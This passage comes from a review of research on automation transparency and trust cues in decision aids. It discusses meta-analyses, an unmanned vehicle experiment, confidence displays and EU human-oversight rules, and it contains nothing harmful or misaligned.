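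A meta-analysis avoids this by combining effect sizes, but the meta-analyses are also inconclusive. The 2024 unmanned vehicle paper cites *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023), along with the 2020 and 2022 reviews, as evidence that transparency can make people's use of automation more accurate without taking more time or effort. By contrast, Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average.

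These findings don't necessarily contradict each other. If a meta-analysis of ten studies estimated a moderate benefit but could not rule out a small harm, it would not justify concluding that transparency helps. "Transparency" also covers very different displays, so an average across studies is weak evidence about any particular one. An earlier review by Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson found that researchers had interpreted the levels of even the same transparency model differently.

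Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed research from 2012 to June 2022 on making trust in AI appropriate, by means such as confidence scores, explanations and warnings. They report a similar problem in this wider field, where researchers have not agreed on what "appropriate trust" means and often confuse it with appropriate reliance. Results from an experiment that measures whether trust ratings match an aid's reliability shouldn't be averaged with results from one that measures whether people reject wrong advice.

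### What happens when the aid is wrong

The unmanned vehicle experiment shows why researchers should report right and wrong advice separately. On each of 200 missions, 131 students chose between two vehicles with help from an aid that recommended the right one 75% of the time. The students had to weigh the vehicles' travel time, fuel use and chance of discovery, and allow for conditions such as rain. In one block, the display showed little more than the weight the aid gave each quality. In the other, it also showed which conditions the aid had taken into account and how it had calculated each score.

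The fuller display increased the hit rate by 0.70 standard deviations among students who saw no confidence information, and by 0.57 among those who did. These are medium to large effects by the usual convention. Sensitivity rose by 0.39 and 0.32 respectively. Students also decided faster, reported less workload and trusted the aid more. But they were no better at rejecting wrong advice, and they were more inclined to agree with the aid.

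Other experiments had similar results. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, people accepted 94% of correct recommendations with high transparency and 88% with medium transparency, but transparency had no overall effect on how often they rejected wrong advice. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, people with more transparent displays rejected wrong advice less often than people with less transparent ones.

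One possible reason is that errors were hard to see even on the fuller display. For example, when the aid in the unmanned vehicle experiment overlooked rain, the rain symbol was missing from its graph. To catch the error, a student had to notice the missing symbol and then compare the graph with the map. A display that listed items "on the map but not in the calculation" would make the error visible, if software independent of the aid could find the difference. The experiment did not test such a display.

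Transparency may also reduce checking. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023), people with more transparent displays checked the aid less, and their decisions were no more accurate. The paper describes the reduced checking as a benefit. That is reasonable when the checks would have found nothing, but people could miss errors if the aid fails in new ways.

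*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, by Onnasch and colleagues, combined 18 experiments that varied how much of a task was automated. More automation improves performance while it works, but people respond worse when it fails. Slides from the National Academies summarize this pattern with a lumberjack analogy, in which the taller tree falls harder. The results show that an average dominated by routine cases can hide a serious loss in the rest. However, the experiments varied the automation and not the display, so they don't establish that trust cues have the same effect.

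### What changes the effect of a cue

In the unmanned vehicle experiment, showing the aid's confidence had no overall benefit. The aid was "highly confident" on half the missions, where it was right 90% of the time, and "somewhat confident" on the other half, where it was right 60% of the time. Students used this information to reject more wrong advice when confidence was lower, but they also rejected more correct advice, so their sensitivity did not change.

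Advice with a 60% chance of being right is worth accepting unless the operator can do better than 60% alone. In McGuirl and Sarter's icing experiment, where displaying confidence helped, the aid was right only 25% of the time when its confidence was low, so pilots did better by disagreeing with it then. A confidence display is therefore most likely to help when its low values fall below the operator's own accuracy, as they do for the survey drones in fog.

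Whether people get the information in training or on the display also seems to matter. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, gave people an imperfect aid for avoiding collisions at sea. In one experiment, telling people beforehand which features of the situation the aid used made them follow its advice more and perform better. In the other, showing the aid's confidence beside each recommendation had no benefit. The two experiments presented different information, so they don't prove that training works better than a display, but they are a good reason to compare the two before adding anything to the screen.

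Time pressure reduces accuracy whatever the display shows. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, people had either 25 or 12 seconds to decide. Transparency improved their accuracy but did not offset the harm from the shorter limit. Designers should therefore test a display with the time operators will have in practice.

Prompts don't always help. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, people whose trust was inappropriate were told to take their time and check the display carefully, but their decisions did not become more accurate. The instruction may have been too general, whereas the message in Okamura and Yamada's pothole experiments questioned a specific choice.

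### Are the experiments realistic enough?

Many of these experiments used students with little training. The students in the unmanned vehicle experiment were about 20 years old on average and had never done the job. An experienced operator may recognize a bad recommendation that a student would miss, or may have habits that a new display won't change.

The paper cites studies of more experienced people in more realistic tasks, including nuclear plant control and ship navigation, which have generally also found that transparency improves performance. For example, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, tested 34 nautical navigators with an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The dissertation *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* reports effects on awareness and task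 performance in this kind of work, but none on workload. These findings are good evidence against the claim that transparency helps only novices, but they don't settle whether experts catch more of an aid's errors.

Short sessions are a harder problem. The unmanned vehicle experiment lasted two hours, and the students learned after every mission whether the aid had been right. A survey drone operator would use a display for months and often never learn whether cancelling a flight was the right decision. Operators who notice a cue in the first hour may no longer notice it by the tenth week. Repeating the test after several weeks of ordinary use would show whether this happens, but the study would take much longer and participants might drop out.

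The aids in these experiments also fail far more often than many aids in service, so that researchers can see enough responses to wrong advice in a short time. An aid that is wrong on 25% of 200 missions gives each participant 50 chances to reject wrong advice. If an aid were wrong once in 1,000 decisions, an operator making 100 decisions a day would need 500 working days to get as many chances.

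The high failure rate can still lead a designer to choose the wrong display. If operators keep the acceptance rates from the invented test but the aid is right 98% of the time, they make about 93 right decisions per 100 with display A and about 90 with display B. B's advantage disappears once the aid is right more than about 92% of the time, because operators then lose more by rejecting right advice than they gain by rejecting wrong advice. At 98%, B is still the better choice only if accepting a wrong recommendation does at least four times as much harm as rejecting a right one, as it probably does for an aid that warns of collisions.

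Even this calculation may make B look better than it is, because people may catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. In the experiment on varying reliability, people with highly transparent displays rejected wrong advice less often when the aid was more reliable.

Researchers can instead let the aid work correctly for a long time and then make it fail once, without warning. This is closer to what an operator would face, but each participant provides only one data point. Researchers would need about 93 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 50% in the share who catch the failure, at the usual 5% significance level. A company could use the ordinary kind of test to choose between several designs, then try the best one with a rare failure.

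### Is trust needed as a concept?

Researchers could perhaps stop measuring trust if reliance is what affects safety and they can observe it directly. Trust ratings are indirect, and trust is only one influence on reliance.

A model by Lebiere and colleagues gives this view some support. They assume people need no special mental mechanism to adjust their reliance. The model stores each experience as a situation, a choice and an outcome. For a new case, it combines the outcomes of similar cases, giving more weight to recent and frequent ones, and selects the option with the best expected outcome. Using only this general account of learning and memory, the model matched people's reliance on a search assistant.

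But the model still calculates the assistant's expected performance, which is close to what trust means here. The model therefore explains where trust could come from more than it shows that the concept is unnecessary.

Researchers should judge a display by reliance and its results, but measuring trust is also useful for finding out why a display failed. Suppose operators accept 18 of 20 wrong recommendations. If they thought each one had a 90% chance of being right, the display failed to convey the doubt. If they thought the chance was 40% and accepted anyway, they understood the cue but lacked the time, authority or information to do anything else. Reliance is the same in both cases, but only the first calls for a better cue.

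### What European rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include those for certain uses in fields such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and safety components of some regulated products. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

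- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it safely

These requirements do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had moved the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

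The Act affects aircraft, including drones and their control equipment, indirectly through aviation rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published more specific guidance on machine learning, with a second issue in 2024. EASA asks developers to give users clear explanations that help them judge whether an output is appropriate. The amount of detail should suit the task and the user's expertise, and the timing should suit the urgency. Users should be able to request more detail, and the explanation should indicate how reliable the output is.

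EASA's guidance covers much of what a trust cue has to do, but a display could follow it and still fail. In the unmanned vehicle experiment, the fuller display explained each recommendation clearly, and some students also saw how confident the aid was, but the explanations did not help them reject wrong advice. Article 14 also sets no minimum for how many wrong outputs a person must catch. A company that wants to show its operators can disregard a bad recommendation would have to measure how often they do, and report a result such as 14 rejections out of 20 with display B.
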